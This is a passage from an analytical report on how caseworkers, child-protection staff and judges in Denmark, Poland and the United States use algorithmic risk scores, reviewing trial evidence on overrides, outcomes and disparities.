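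The finding that deference is rare is less convincing. Five of the 13 were not yet using their tool in daily work, so they could only predict their behaviour. Few professionals would tell an interviewer that they accept whatever the tool recommends, and at least one American practitioner said that staff were told not to rely on the score alone. The one person Snow classed as deferring had first said that even five flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described a child with five flags whom the practitioner had met and had not worried about, she said she would investigate at once. Her answer may have been ordinary caution, since missing a child in danger is far worse than making an unnecessary visit.

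### What Danish caseworkers wanted from a prediction

The Danish employment agency began predicting newly unemployed people's risk of long-term unemployment. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, found that the prediction's value was unclear to both caseworkers and the unemployed. A caseworker who learns that a man is at high risk still does not know whether he needs a course, a doctor or a different internship.

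The researchers also asked caseworkers what kind of help they would want. About 35 to 40 attended a workshop in October 2019, though only nine or ten of them had worked in a job centre. They discussed an invented 40-year-old woman with arthritis and early signs of depression, and voted on what an algorithm should do at four points in her case:

| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | No algorithm |
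|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin an internship gently | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to move her to a less demanding internship for health reasons | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Many of the caseworkers wanted an algorithm's advice because it would strengthen their position with other people. A manager has to approve the cost of medical records, for example, and a recommendation would support the caseworker's request. It would also let the caseworker point to the results of many similar people when talking to someone reluctant to accept an internship.

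A tool's advice can matter even if it never changes a caseworker's mind. Suppose a caseworker already wants medical records, but the manager usually refuses to pay for them. If the algorithm's advice persuades the manager to pay, the tool has changed the outcome. But the caseworker may mention the advice only when it supports what they want, which is a kind of selective adherence. One participant wanted the advice kept out of the file so that the decision would remain the caseworker's own.

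Later interviews with job centre staff suggested that the workshop votes had oversimplified the decisions. Requesting medical records had seemed almost routine in the workshop, but caseworkers explained that some clients take the request as a sign of distrust, so the timing matters. Workshop participants also had worries. One feared that caseworkers would lose some of their professional skill, and compared the tool to satellite navigation, which leaves people lost in a city when they have to find their own way.

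### Poland's profiles

Polish job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Clerks entered facts such as age, sex and disability, then interviewed each person and chose the closest answers from fixed lists. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. According to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, each entry received between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the profile.

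A person's profile determined which kinds of help they could apply for. The first profile was for people who would probably find work quickly. The second was for people who needed more help, and they received most of the help given. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little in practice. The Berlin research institute HIIG puts the shares of people in the three profiles at 2%, 65% and 33%.

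The labour ministry intended the profile as advice, and clerks could refuse it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, cites early statistics showing that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. They seldom refused it mainly because they lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Practice varied between offices. In many areas clerks in effect left the decision to the computer, while in others the profile was one part of a wider assessment. Some clerks adjusted the result to what the unemployed person expected.

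The system's quality cannot explain why clerks accepted it so often. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the system's data were unreliable and that its designers had misapplied a statistical model from psychology. The designers had also fitted the formula to their assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

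More recent work treats the Polish case as a failure of human oversight. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' seminar notice *Human in the loop* announces evidence from Sztandar-Sztanderska that frontline staff relied too much on the algorithm. *How context matters* (2025), a paper on the same system, argues that earlier research concentrated on individual officials' mental limitations. It adds four kinds of influence on how staff supervise a tool: policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself. This fits the clerks' own reasons, since workload and fear of supervisors both come from the organisation.

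The scheme ended because of a legal defect that had little to do with overrides. Poland's Supreme Audit Office had found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned the third profile. The Human Rights Commissioner then took the scheme to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the Court ruled that parliament should have specified by statute which data the system could use, not left this to the government. The government proposed an amendment to abolish profiling by December 2019.

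### Three offices with the same override rate

A low override rate can mean that the tool is good, that officials are too tired to notice its mistakes, or that overriding costs them too much. Suppose that three municipalities each use a program like Jonas's for 1,000 claims, and that officials in each record 10 overrides. The rate is 1% everywhere, but the rest of the numbers differ:

| | Accurate program | Tired officials | Costly overrides |
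|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals that officials notice | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions issued | 2 | 90 | 90 |

An ordinary log would contain only the overrides. To find the municipality with the accurate program, an independent reviewer could draw 200 accepted claims at random from each office and decide them again. The reviewer would expect to find at most one error in the first municipality and about 18 in each of the others.

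That review would not distinguish tired officials from officials who are afraid to object. To tell them apart, the managers could drop the requirement for a supervisor's signature during the next 1,000 claims. If the new claims are similar, overrides would stay near 10 if officials do not notice the mistakes, and rise towards 60 if they had been noticing them but keeping quiet. Asking officials to record in confidence whether they agree with each proposal would be less disruptive, but it works only if they believe their supervisors will not see the answers.

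Managers may prefer to check how long officials keep each file open, because the software already records it, but that time is weak evidence by itself. Officials whose program is right 99% of the time may stop opening files too, and their decisions will still be mostly correct until the program fails.

Poland seems to have combined the second and third situations, since clerks mentioned both lack of time and fear of supervisors. A reviewer there would have had a harder job, because a profile, unlike a benefit payment, has no correct value. They would have had to find out, for example, whether people in the third profile found work more often when given the help reserved for the second profile.

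Officials can also avoid an override by changing what they enter, as Jonas could with the question about Maria's second job. If officials in one of the three municipalities did this in 50 of 1,000 cases, the override rate would still be 1%, even though they had rejected the program's likely result in 60 cases. A reviewer could discover this only by comparing the entries with the documents in the file or by asking the claimants.

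## Why do similar risk scores have different effects in child protection agencies?

Since 2016, several American counties have given child protection staff similar risk scores, and researchers have compared decisions made with and without them. In one Colorado county, children had fewer later hospital visits for injuries if staff had the score when discussing their cases than if they didn't. In another, staff seldom changed their minds after seeing the score. Differences in how the counties used the score may partly explain these results, but the studies also measured different outcomes in different populations, and some had too few cases to detect anything but a large effect.

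An agency usually learns about a child when someone, often a teacher, doctor or police officer, calls a hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. Staff then have a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. Nationally, they investigate about half of these reports, which agencies call referrals. A child may die if staff wrongly close a referral, but a mistaken investigation puts a family through an intrusive and often stigmatising inquiry.

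The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group at Auckland University of Technology, helped design several of these tools. The scores run from 1 to 20 and typically rank children by the risk that the authorities will place them in foster care within two years. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied a Colorado county where a score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5%, 15 meant 14% and 20 meant 48%. The model used several hundred facts from past records, and most of its predictive power came from the household's earlier contact with the agency.

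The score did not use the new allegation. A child with no history could therefore score low even if the caller described sexual abuse, which state law required the agency to investigate. A child with a long history could score high even if the caller described nothing the law counts as abuse.

Foster care is also only a stand-in for harm. The first version of the tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicted new referrals as well. The county's Department of Human Services says it dropped the referral prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect (*Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, 2024). The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely as the likelihood that a child will experience harm.

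### Who saw the score

Grimon and Mills report a large randomised trial. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another, from Northampton County, Pennsylvania. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of staff meetings from a third trial, in Douglas County, Colorado.

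Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a software limitation in a large Western county, where the case system could display the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, examined whether racial disparities changed when Allegheny County introduced its tool.

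| Agency and study | Who saw the score, and when | Rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado trial county (Grimon and Mills) | Teams of about five, after hearing the allegation | Use was voluntary and the team had to agree on a decision | Fewer hospital visits that suggest maltreatment, with no rise in investigations |
| Northampton County (Baron and colleagues) | Supervisors, alongside the usual case records | The supervisor decided | More services and foster care for children at highest risk, and fewer later referrals |
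| Douglas County (Eiermann and colleagues) | Teams of caseworkers, in randomly chosen meetings | The team decided | Two recorded changes of decision because of a high score |
| Large Western county (Haim and Vaithianathan) | A lead supervisor and up to three caseworkers, in the morning only | The team decided | Fewer investigations of low-risk referrals, an effect that faded |
| Allegheny County (Rittenhouse and colleagues) | Staff and supervisors who screen hotline calls | The highest scores led to an investigation unless a supervisor overrode the default | Smaller gaps between Black and white children |

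### Fewer injuries, the same number of investigations

The Colorado trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Three or four teams met every weekday morning. Somebody read out the allegation, and one member, usually the supervisor, looked the family up in the tool. The screen showed a risk score for a randomly chosen group of households and no score for the rest. The team then talked until everyone agreed. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group, so the researchers could compare families that always had a score with families that never did.

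Teams did not have to consult the tool, but they recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one. They investigated about 30% of referrals, and the score did not change that share.

Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to count six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, including injuries, emergencies, exposure to drugs, and visits that better care at home might have prevented. Injury admissions fell 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, and the margin of error runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise.

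The other five measures also fell, though none of the six changes was statistically significant on its own. An index combining all six fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely significant. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children. The researchers chose the six measures before the trial, but not the formula for combining them. Other formulas gave similar results, though the weakest had a 10% probability of arising by chance.

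In the most striking result, about 0.6% of children had hospital records in the worst one per cent of the whole sample when the score was used, compared with 1.5% without it, a difference of roughly 20 children. This difference is hard to attribute to chance, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. Visits where a doctor had recorded maltreatment were too rare to show a reliable change.

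For 11% of the children in the group with the score, a technical fault kept it off the screen when the team tried to look it up. These children did no better than those in the group without the score, which supports the idea that the score itself made a difference.

If the number of investigations stayed the same, the improvement must have come from a better choice of families to investigate, or from something else the agency did for families. The evidence for better choices is fairly good. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was lower in the group with the score. The agency had sent no investigator to these families, so harm was probably lower because the teams had missed fewer endangered children. Among children who were investigated, investigators found injuries on about 11% with the score and 6% without it. The investigators normally did not see the score,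 so it is unlikely to have made them look harder.

### How staff used a score they did not follow

The teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score. But they chose better among children with similar scores, so they must have used other information.

Grimon and Mills think the score freed up the teams' attention. Suppose a teacher reports a bruise on a boy whose family has had nine earlier referrals. Without a score, the team may spend most of its time piecing together that history. With a high score, such as 17, everyone knows at once that the history is serious, and somebody may ask what has changed at home since the last visit. The team may then learn that the mother's violent former partner has moved back in, which the model did not take into account.

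The notes teams took during discussions fit this account. When a score was available, the share of discussions that mentioned timing, with words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose by 4.3 percentage points. Mentions of siblings or custody rose by 4.1 points, though the statistical evidence for that increase is weaker. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated referrals, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Discussions did not become noticeably shorter, which makes sense if teams spent the saved time on other questions.

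But the notes changed only slightly. A statistical model that sorted them by topic was only slightly better than chance at identifying which teams had the score. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing any number at all reminded teams to think about the family's past. If so, an agency might get some of the same benefit from a printed checklist, which would be much cheaper to build and easier to explain to parents.

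In Douglas County, by contrast, risk scores seem to have had little effect on decisions. The county filmed 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable, covering 207 referrals. From the transcripts, Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, caseworkers said the tool gave too much weight to old records and lacked context. They did not object in principle to using a tool, but the researchers identified only two occasions on which a high score changed a decision.

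This is less of a contradiction than it appears. Someone reading a transcript can spot a change of mind if it is announced, but can't tell that a team reached a different decision because the score prompted an extra question before they had decided anything. The caseworkers were also right that the tool relied on old records. The Colorado trial county had used examples to train its staff not to decide from the score alone.

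A small number of changed decisions could also matter a great deal. In the Colorado trial, the 20 or so children who avoided the worst group were less than 1% of the children in the group with the score. In Douglas County, if half of the 207 referrals came with a score, the two recorded changes were about 2% of them. Nobody knows whether those two decisions protected a child, but the small number of changes alone does not show that the tool was useless.

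The transcripts do show a risk that caseworkers will learn little from a score if they discount it whenever they disagree with it. Dutch police officers showed a similar tendency, trusting recommendations more when they matched their professional judgement. A team can always say that the tool lacks context, and this will sometimes be an excuse.

### Allegheny's default

In Allegheny County, if a referral receives one of the highest scores, the tool recommends an investigation, which goes ahead unless a supervisor overrides the recommendation.

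Grimon and Mills estimated the effect in their county of a stricter version of this rule, under which investigation would be compulsory above some score. They looked at children with a score of 20 whom the teams had not investigated. When teams did not have the tool, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so compulsory investigation might have reached many children in danger. When teams had the tool, the figure was only 0.1. The teams had already picked out most of the endangered children, and a compulsory rule would mainly have added visits to families who did not need one.

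The value of a default therefore depends on what staff do without it. In a hypothetical example, two offices each close 70 referrals with a score of 20. Staff in the first office ignore the score, and 14 of the 70 children later come to harm. Staff in the second consider it carefully, and four children come to harm. Investigating all 70 referrals would have taken five visits for each child who came to harm in the first office, but more than 17 in the second.

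This estimate is uncertain because few children score 20, and the difference between 0.6 and 0.1 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. It also measures how much harm children suffered, whereas a manager would want to know how much of that harm an investigation would have prevented. Of the children with the highest scores, 30% had already had an investigation in the year before the referral, and another investigation might have achieved little.

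Grimon and Mills also tested a more extreme rule, under which the agency would investigate only the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the rule, it did no better than the teams that had the score, although the data could not clearly separate the two. The rule would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families. It would have been illegal too, because some allegations require an investigation whatever the score, and a high score does not justify one without a suitable allegation.

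Evidence from Allegheny County suggests that overrides can be useful. Decisions moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool. For a time, however, a technical fault made it show some scores that were too high or too low, and staff were less likely to follow these than correct ones. They could not recalculate the scores, so they presumably noticed that the wrong ones did not fit the rest of the file. A rule without overrides would have forced staff to act on the wrong scores.

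### Which outcome did the researchers count?

Northampton's results are closest to what most people would expect of a risk score. In the trial, supervisors handled 4,752 child referrals over 14 months and received a score for some of them, chosen at random. Baron and colleagues found that the score led to more services and foster care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell.

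The increase in placements is hard to interpret by itself. If a tool predicts foster care and supervisors respond to a high score by placing the child in foster care, the prediction comes true partly because they saw the score. The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool* reports that Northampton ordered a screening tool for supervisors from the Auckland centre, and that the tool's score predicts future child welfare involvement. If the county used that tool in the trial, even the extra services might count as the involvement it predicts.

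Fewer later referrals are better evidence that children benefited, but they are still an imperfect measure. A child who moves to a foster home no longer lives with the people who prompted the first call, so referrals may fall for that reason alone. That could still be a real gain in safety, but the count doesn't measure what the child lost by leaving home. Services could raise the count, because they bring the family into contact with more professionals who are legally required to report what they see.

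The Colorado trial shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. Referrals fell by only 5% when teams had the score, well within the range of chance. Referrals from the police fell by 12.5% and those from schools and other educators rose by about 8%, but neither change was statistically significant. If Grimon and Mills had counted only referrals, they would have reported that the tool had no clear effect. Baron and colleagues did not count hospital visits, so readers cannot tell whether the two tools had similar effects on children.

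Allegheny's evaluators changed their measures between two studies of the same tool. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Under this definition, closing a referral counted as accurate even if the child broke an arm a week later, as long as nobody called the hotline.

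The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), counted it as an improvement if staff investigated a larger share of higher-risk children. It also looked at later referrals and removals from home. The Colorado county has the best evidence of better health, but its tool would have failed on the first measure because teams there investigated high-scoring children no more often than before.

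Neither Allegheny evaluation was a randomised trial. *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) describes the first evaluation's methods as strong but less robust than a trial. The evaluators compared trends before and after the county introduced the tool, so a new manager or a change in hotline staffing at the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the score.

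### Racial and income disparities

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that gaps between Black and white children in Allegheny narrowed in investigations, case openings and removals from home after the tool was introduced. For race, this is the reverse of what critics of these tools fear, which is that a score built on past records will lead agencies to investigate Black and poor families even more often. Earlier researchers had found no change in disparities there after the tool's introduction, but they also found that staff who had the score made much less unequal decisions than the tool alone would have made.

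In the Colorado trial, teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, while teams with the score investigated the two groups at about the same rate. Seeing a low score may have led staff to treat the family like any other low-risk family. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. In Northampton, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, but this does not show that it narrowed them.

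The results for income are less encouraging. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise two studies of agencies that use risk scores after an investigation has begun. In the first, some counties in a state investigated more poor families when they used the tool, while disparities fell in other counties. The second study, which covered 121 counties, found smaller racial gaps but possibly more intervention in poor families.

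Part of this variation may come from how the agencies worked before they had a score. In Colorado, the tool narrowed a gap in how teams treated low-scoring children. An agency whose teams already treat these children alike has no such gap to narrow, so the same score can only leave their treatment unchanged or make it worse.

### How far does embedding explain the differences?

Douglas County and the trial county, both in Colorado, used their scores in similar ways but had different results, which suggests that embedding is not the main cause. The same centre designed their tools, and both showed a score from 1 to 20 to a team that remained free to decide. There is evidence of fewer injuries in one county, while the other became an example of modest impact.

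Much of this contrast probably comes from how the tools were studied. According to Grimon and Mills, the wider Douglas trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was too small to detect effects on what happened to children later. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and the county assigned the score by team and day, so the same family could be discussed without a score in March and with one in June, which blurred the comparison. The trial therefore does not show whether the Douglas County tool prevented as many injuries as the other county's tool, or none.

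Differences in how agencies made the scores part of routine work, which the studies did not measure, could still help explain the different effects. Managers in the trial county encouraged teams to consult the score, and the researchers believe that colleagues reinforced the habit in meetings. Racial and other disparities fell more in larger teams on some measures, although the county had not assigned team sizes at random. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) recommends benchmarks to increase staff buy-in and use of the tool.

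Embedding is a more plausible explanation for the effect in Northampton. A supervisor there could act on a high score without persuading four colleagues, and seems to have had services to offer. A team in the other counties could only decide whether to send an investigator, who would then make a fresh assessment without the score. But the families also differed, and Northampton may have had more high-risk children whom nobody had visited recently.

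In the Western county, Haim and Vaithianathan compared teams within one workforce. They used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each for one person in one referral, to measure how the gap between morning and afternoon decisions changed once the morning teams had the score. The teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk referrals and gave a milder form of assessment to more of the cases they accepted. They did not treat higher-risk referrals differently. The effects were small and strongest in the first months.

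Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that office routines and staff discretion limited the score's influence. Staff may have paid attention to it for a few months and then returned to their old habits. But the gap between morning and afternoon decisions could also have closed because staff learned from the scores they saw in the morning and applied what they learned in the afternoon. In that case, the tool would still be affecting decisions even though the measured effect had disappeared. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether afternoon decisions had become more like morning ones, or morning decisions more like afternoon ones.

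Fading cannot explain the Douglas transcripts, because the recordings began soon after the county introduced its tool. In the Colorado trial, the reduction in harm was about the same for children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the sample. It disappeared for children in the last quarter, but the researchers had little time left to observe their hospital visits.

Local populations and practices also limit what a score can change. The Colorado trial county investigated 30% of referrals, well below the national figure of about half. A county that investigates half may be investigating many low-risk families it could safely leave alone, whereas a more selective county investigates fewer of them. The same score can also correspond to different risks in different counties. When Eiermann and colleagues collected their data, a score of 20 meant a 35% risk of foster care in Douglas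 County, compared with 48% in the trial county.

Chance could explain much of the remaining variation. The Colorado trial had a 73% chance of detecting an effect on injuries as large as the one it found, using a lenient test. If two counties each ran a trial of that size, and the true effect in both was the one Colorado found, there would be a 39% chance that only one of them detected it. Researchers would then probably attribute the difference to something the successful county had done.

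The Colorado results have also changed as Grimon and Mills corrected them. An earlier draft reported that teams with the score became less likely to investigate high-scoring families. The researchers later traced this to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings, where workers did not use the tool, and removed those children from the sample. After finding an error in a software calculation, they also withdrew a claim that the reduction in disparities was statistically significant. They deserve credit for these corrections, which also show how sensitive such findings are to ordinary decisions about data.

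The studies differ in how independent they are of the tools' developers. Grimon and Mills declare that their trial belongs to a research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Vaithianathan developed the tool with colleagues at the Auckland centre, which also supplied the scores and the random assignments. However, the researchers registered the trial in advance, took their main outcomes from hospitals rather than the agency, and had funding from a Princeton University centre. Vaithianathan is also an author of the Western and Allegheny studies, but the Western study reported small effects that faded, so her involvement has not always led to favourable results. Eiermann and colleagues had no part in developing the Douglas tool.

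A county could test embedding directly by showing the score to every team and randomly choosing which referrals also fall under a default like Allegheny's. If adding the default changed hospital visits half as much as the score did, the trial would need nearly 19,000 children, about four times the Colorado sample, to have the same chance of detecting the effect. The Colorado county took 17 months to enrol 4,681 children, so it would need almost six years to enrol nearly 19,000 alone, or about 17 months if three similar counties joined.

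## What happened when courts were told to consult risk scores?

When American courts began giving judges risk scores, the judges changed some of their decisions, but researchers have found no clear fall in crime as a result. In Kentucky and Virginia, even the effect on decisions weakened over time. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed studies of pretrial and sentencing decisions and concluded that such aids have had at most modest effects so far, though economists had expected much more.

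Most of these studies concern the period just after an arrest, when a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, or set cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to be released. No court has yet found the defendant guilty, so judges are supposed to avoid jail unless they see a serious risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime.

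### The promised reduction in crime

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated release decisions that followed a machine learning model's predictions. They estimated that this could reduce crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

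Such estimates are difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. Kleinberg and colleagues partly overcame this problem by relying on the almost random assignment of cases to judges, which means that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 commit a crime, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, of whom 15 do. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour they know, and simulate jailing the ten that the model rates riskiest. If six of those ten were among the 18, only 12 of the remaining 80 commit a crime. That is three fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people jailed.

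The estimate assumes that courts act on the prediction every time. A judge who sees the score but releases a high-risk defendant anyway gives up that part of the gain. Judges might care about more than the outcome the model predicts, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked violent crime and racial disparities separately, and found that the model could reduce both. But they could not show how judges would respond to the scores, because no judge had used their model.

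### Kentucky's default

In June 2011, House Bill 463 required Kentucky's judges to consider risk scores, which they could already consult if they chose. The slides for Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* explain that the law also made a bond requiring no money the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges had to give a reason for deciding otherwise.

In the following months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020). More than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the magazine.

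The 13 points also overstate how many more people went home, because many defendants who have to post bail can pay it. If ten of every 13 defendants affected would have paid, the law spared those ten the expense but kept only three more people out of jail. Stevenson found that overall pretrial release rose only slightly.

Kentucky introduced two requirements at once. Judges had to look at the score, and they had to justify departing from the default. Albright later separated the two effects by comparing cases with and without a lenient recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. For example, if judges would have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases without the recommendation, they would have been lenient in 65 to 70 with it.

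Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a judge releases a man who then robs a shop, the judge can point out that the state's tool recommended release. Even if the score gave the judge no new information, the recommendation made it safer to act on. This plausibly explains the first months, but it explains less well why judges later returned to their earlier practice, because a recommendation should have protected them as well in 2016 as in 2011.

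Albright found in an earlier study that the law widened the gap between Black and white defendants, for two reasons. Judges in mostly white counties became more lenient than judges elsewhere. Judges also overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

The first reason can create a gap even if every judge treats both groups alike. Suppose one county has 80 white and 20 Black defendants, another has 20 white and 80 Black defendants, and judges in both used to release half of each group without bail. After the law changes, the first county releases 70% of each group without bail and the second releases 55%. Across both counties, 67% of white defendants are now released without bail, compared with 58% of Black defendants. Even a carefully tested score could produce this gap, because the gap comes from which judges use the score.

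### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, but judges kept the final decision. The state wanted to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison and jail, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) first tested whether judges responded to the scores. The tool's recommendation changed at certain cutoffs, so the study compared people just below a cutoff with people just above it, who were otherwise very similar. Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for an alternative to prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated,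 and their sentences were 34% longer. Judges did respond to the scores, but they diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders for whom the tool recommended it.

Stevenson and Doleac then compared how sentences changed for eligible defendants and for those the policy did not cover. For nonviolent offenders, the overall effect on incarceration and sentence length was close to zero because judges gave less prison and jail time to low-scoring people and more to high-scoring people. That shift should have reduced reoffending if the scores helped judges identify dangerous people, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

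The tool could sort many defendants by risk, although even a model the researchers built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. The researchers also considered whether prison made high-risk people more likely to offend later, cancelling out the benefit of locking them up, but found no evidence for this. The explanation they find most convincing is that judges were lenient towards young defendants.

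Young people reoffend more often, so a low age raises the score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young offenders less to blame. Virginia's judges followed both the score and this tradition to some extent:

| | Change in chance of incarceration for young defendants, relative to older ones | Change in sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| What judges did with the score | +4 percentage points | +12% |
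| If judges had followed every recommendation | +15 percentage points | +53% |

Judges therefore spared young defendants most of the harsher treatment the tool would have led to, and so gave up much of its expected benefit. The published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), adds that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

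Sentences for sex offenders fell on average, even though the state had designed the sex offender score only to authorise longer ones. The researchers suggest one possible reason: a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, which resembles what Albright found in Kentucky.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* gives a more favourable account of Virginia, based on more than 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. Judges imposed much less jail time on offenders whom the tool rated low-risk, though the study found that judges still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. This reduction is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's results, because they found longer sentences for high-risk offenders. Counting only low-risk offenders will make the policy look like it reduced incarceration, when it may have shifted jail time from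 low-risk to high-risk offenders.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities increased across the state, but they did increase in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average. Judges were also more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

### Odd and even case numbers in Dane County

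The evidence from Kentucky and Virginia depends on comparing periods, places or people near a cutoff. Dane County, Wisconsin, allowed a randomised trial, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* as the first in real courts to test how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and gives a yes or no for the risk of a new violent crime. A formula combines these results with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", a signed promise to return. Clerks calculated the PSA in every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. They assigned case numbers in order of arrival,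 so prosecutors could not choose which cases came with a printout.

The trial assigned cases for about 30 months. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 of them from the first year, and Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, later compared the decisions with the tool's recommendations:

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
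| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Defendant missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Defendant committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Defendant committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Decision matched the tool's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges agreed with the tool's recommendations more often when they saw its score. Among defendants for whom it recommended cash bail, the share who got it rose from 43% to 52%. Among those for whom it recommended a signature bond, the share who got cash bail fell from 15% to 11%. These changes cancelled out, so judges imposed cash bail equally often overall with and without the score.

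Imai and colleagues also saw signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky. The share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%. The data included only 400 women, and chance would produce a difference this large about one time in five, so they reasonably call this suggestive.

### Did the advice improve the decisions?

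A judge can err by releasing someone on a signature who then misses court, or by demanding money from someone who would have come back without that demand. Researchers cannot observe the second mistake directly, because they never see what that person would have done if released on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues realised that researchers can still use a randomised trial to find out whether the total number of mistakes changes when judges are given risk scores.

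Suppose that each group has 1,000 defendants, and that 300 in each would miss court if given a signature bond. With the score, judges give signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 230 miss court and 520 appear. Since 700 people would have appeared, judges demanded cash needlessly from the other 180, for a total of 410 mistakes. Without the score, 240 of the 750 miss court and 510 appear, so judges demanded cash needlessly from 190 people and made 430 mistakes, 20 more than with the score. If 350 people in each group would miss court instead of 300, both totals fall by 50 and the difference is still 20. Researchers do not need to know how many would miss court, because random assignment makes that number about the same in both groups.

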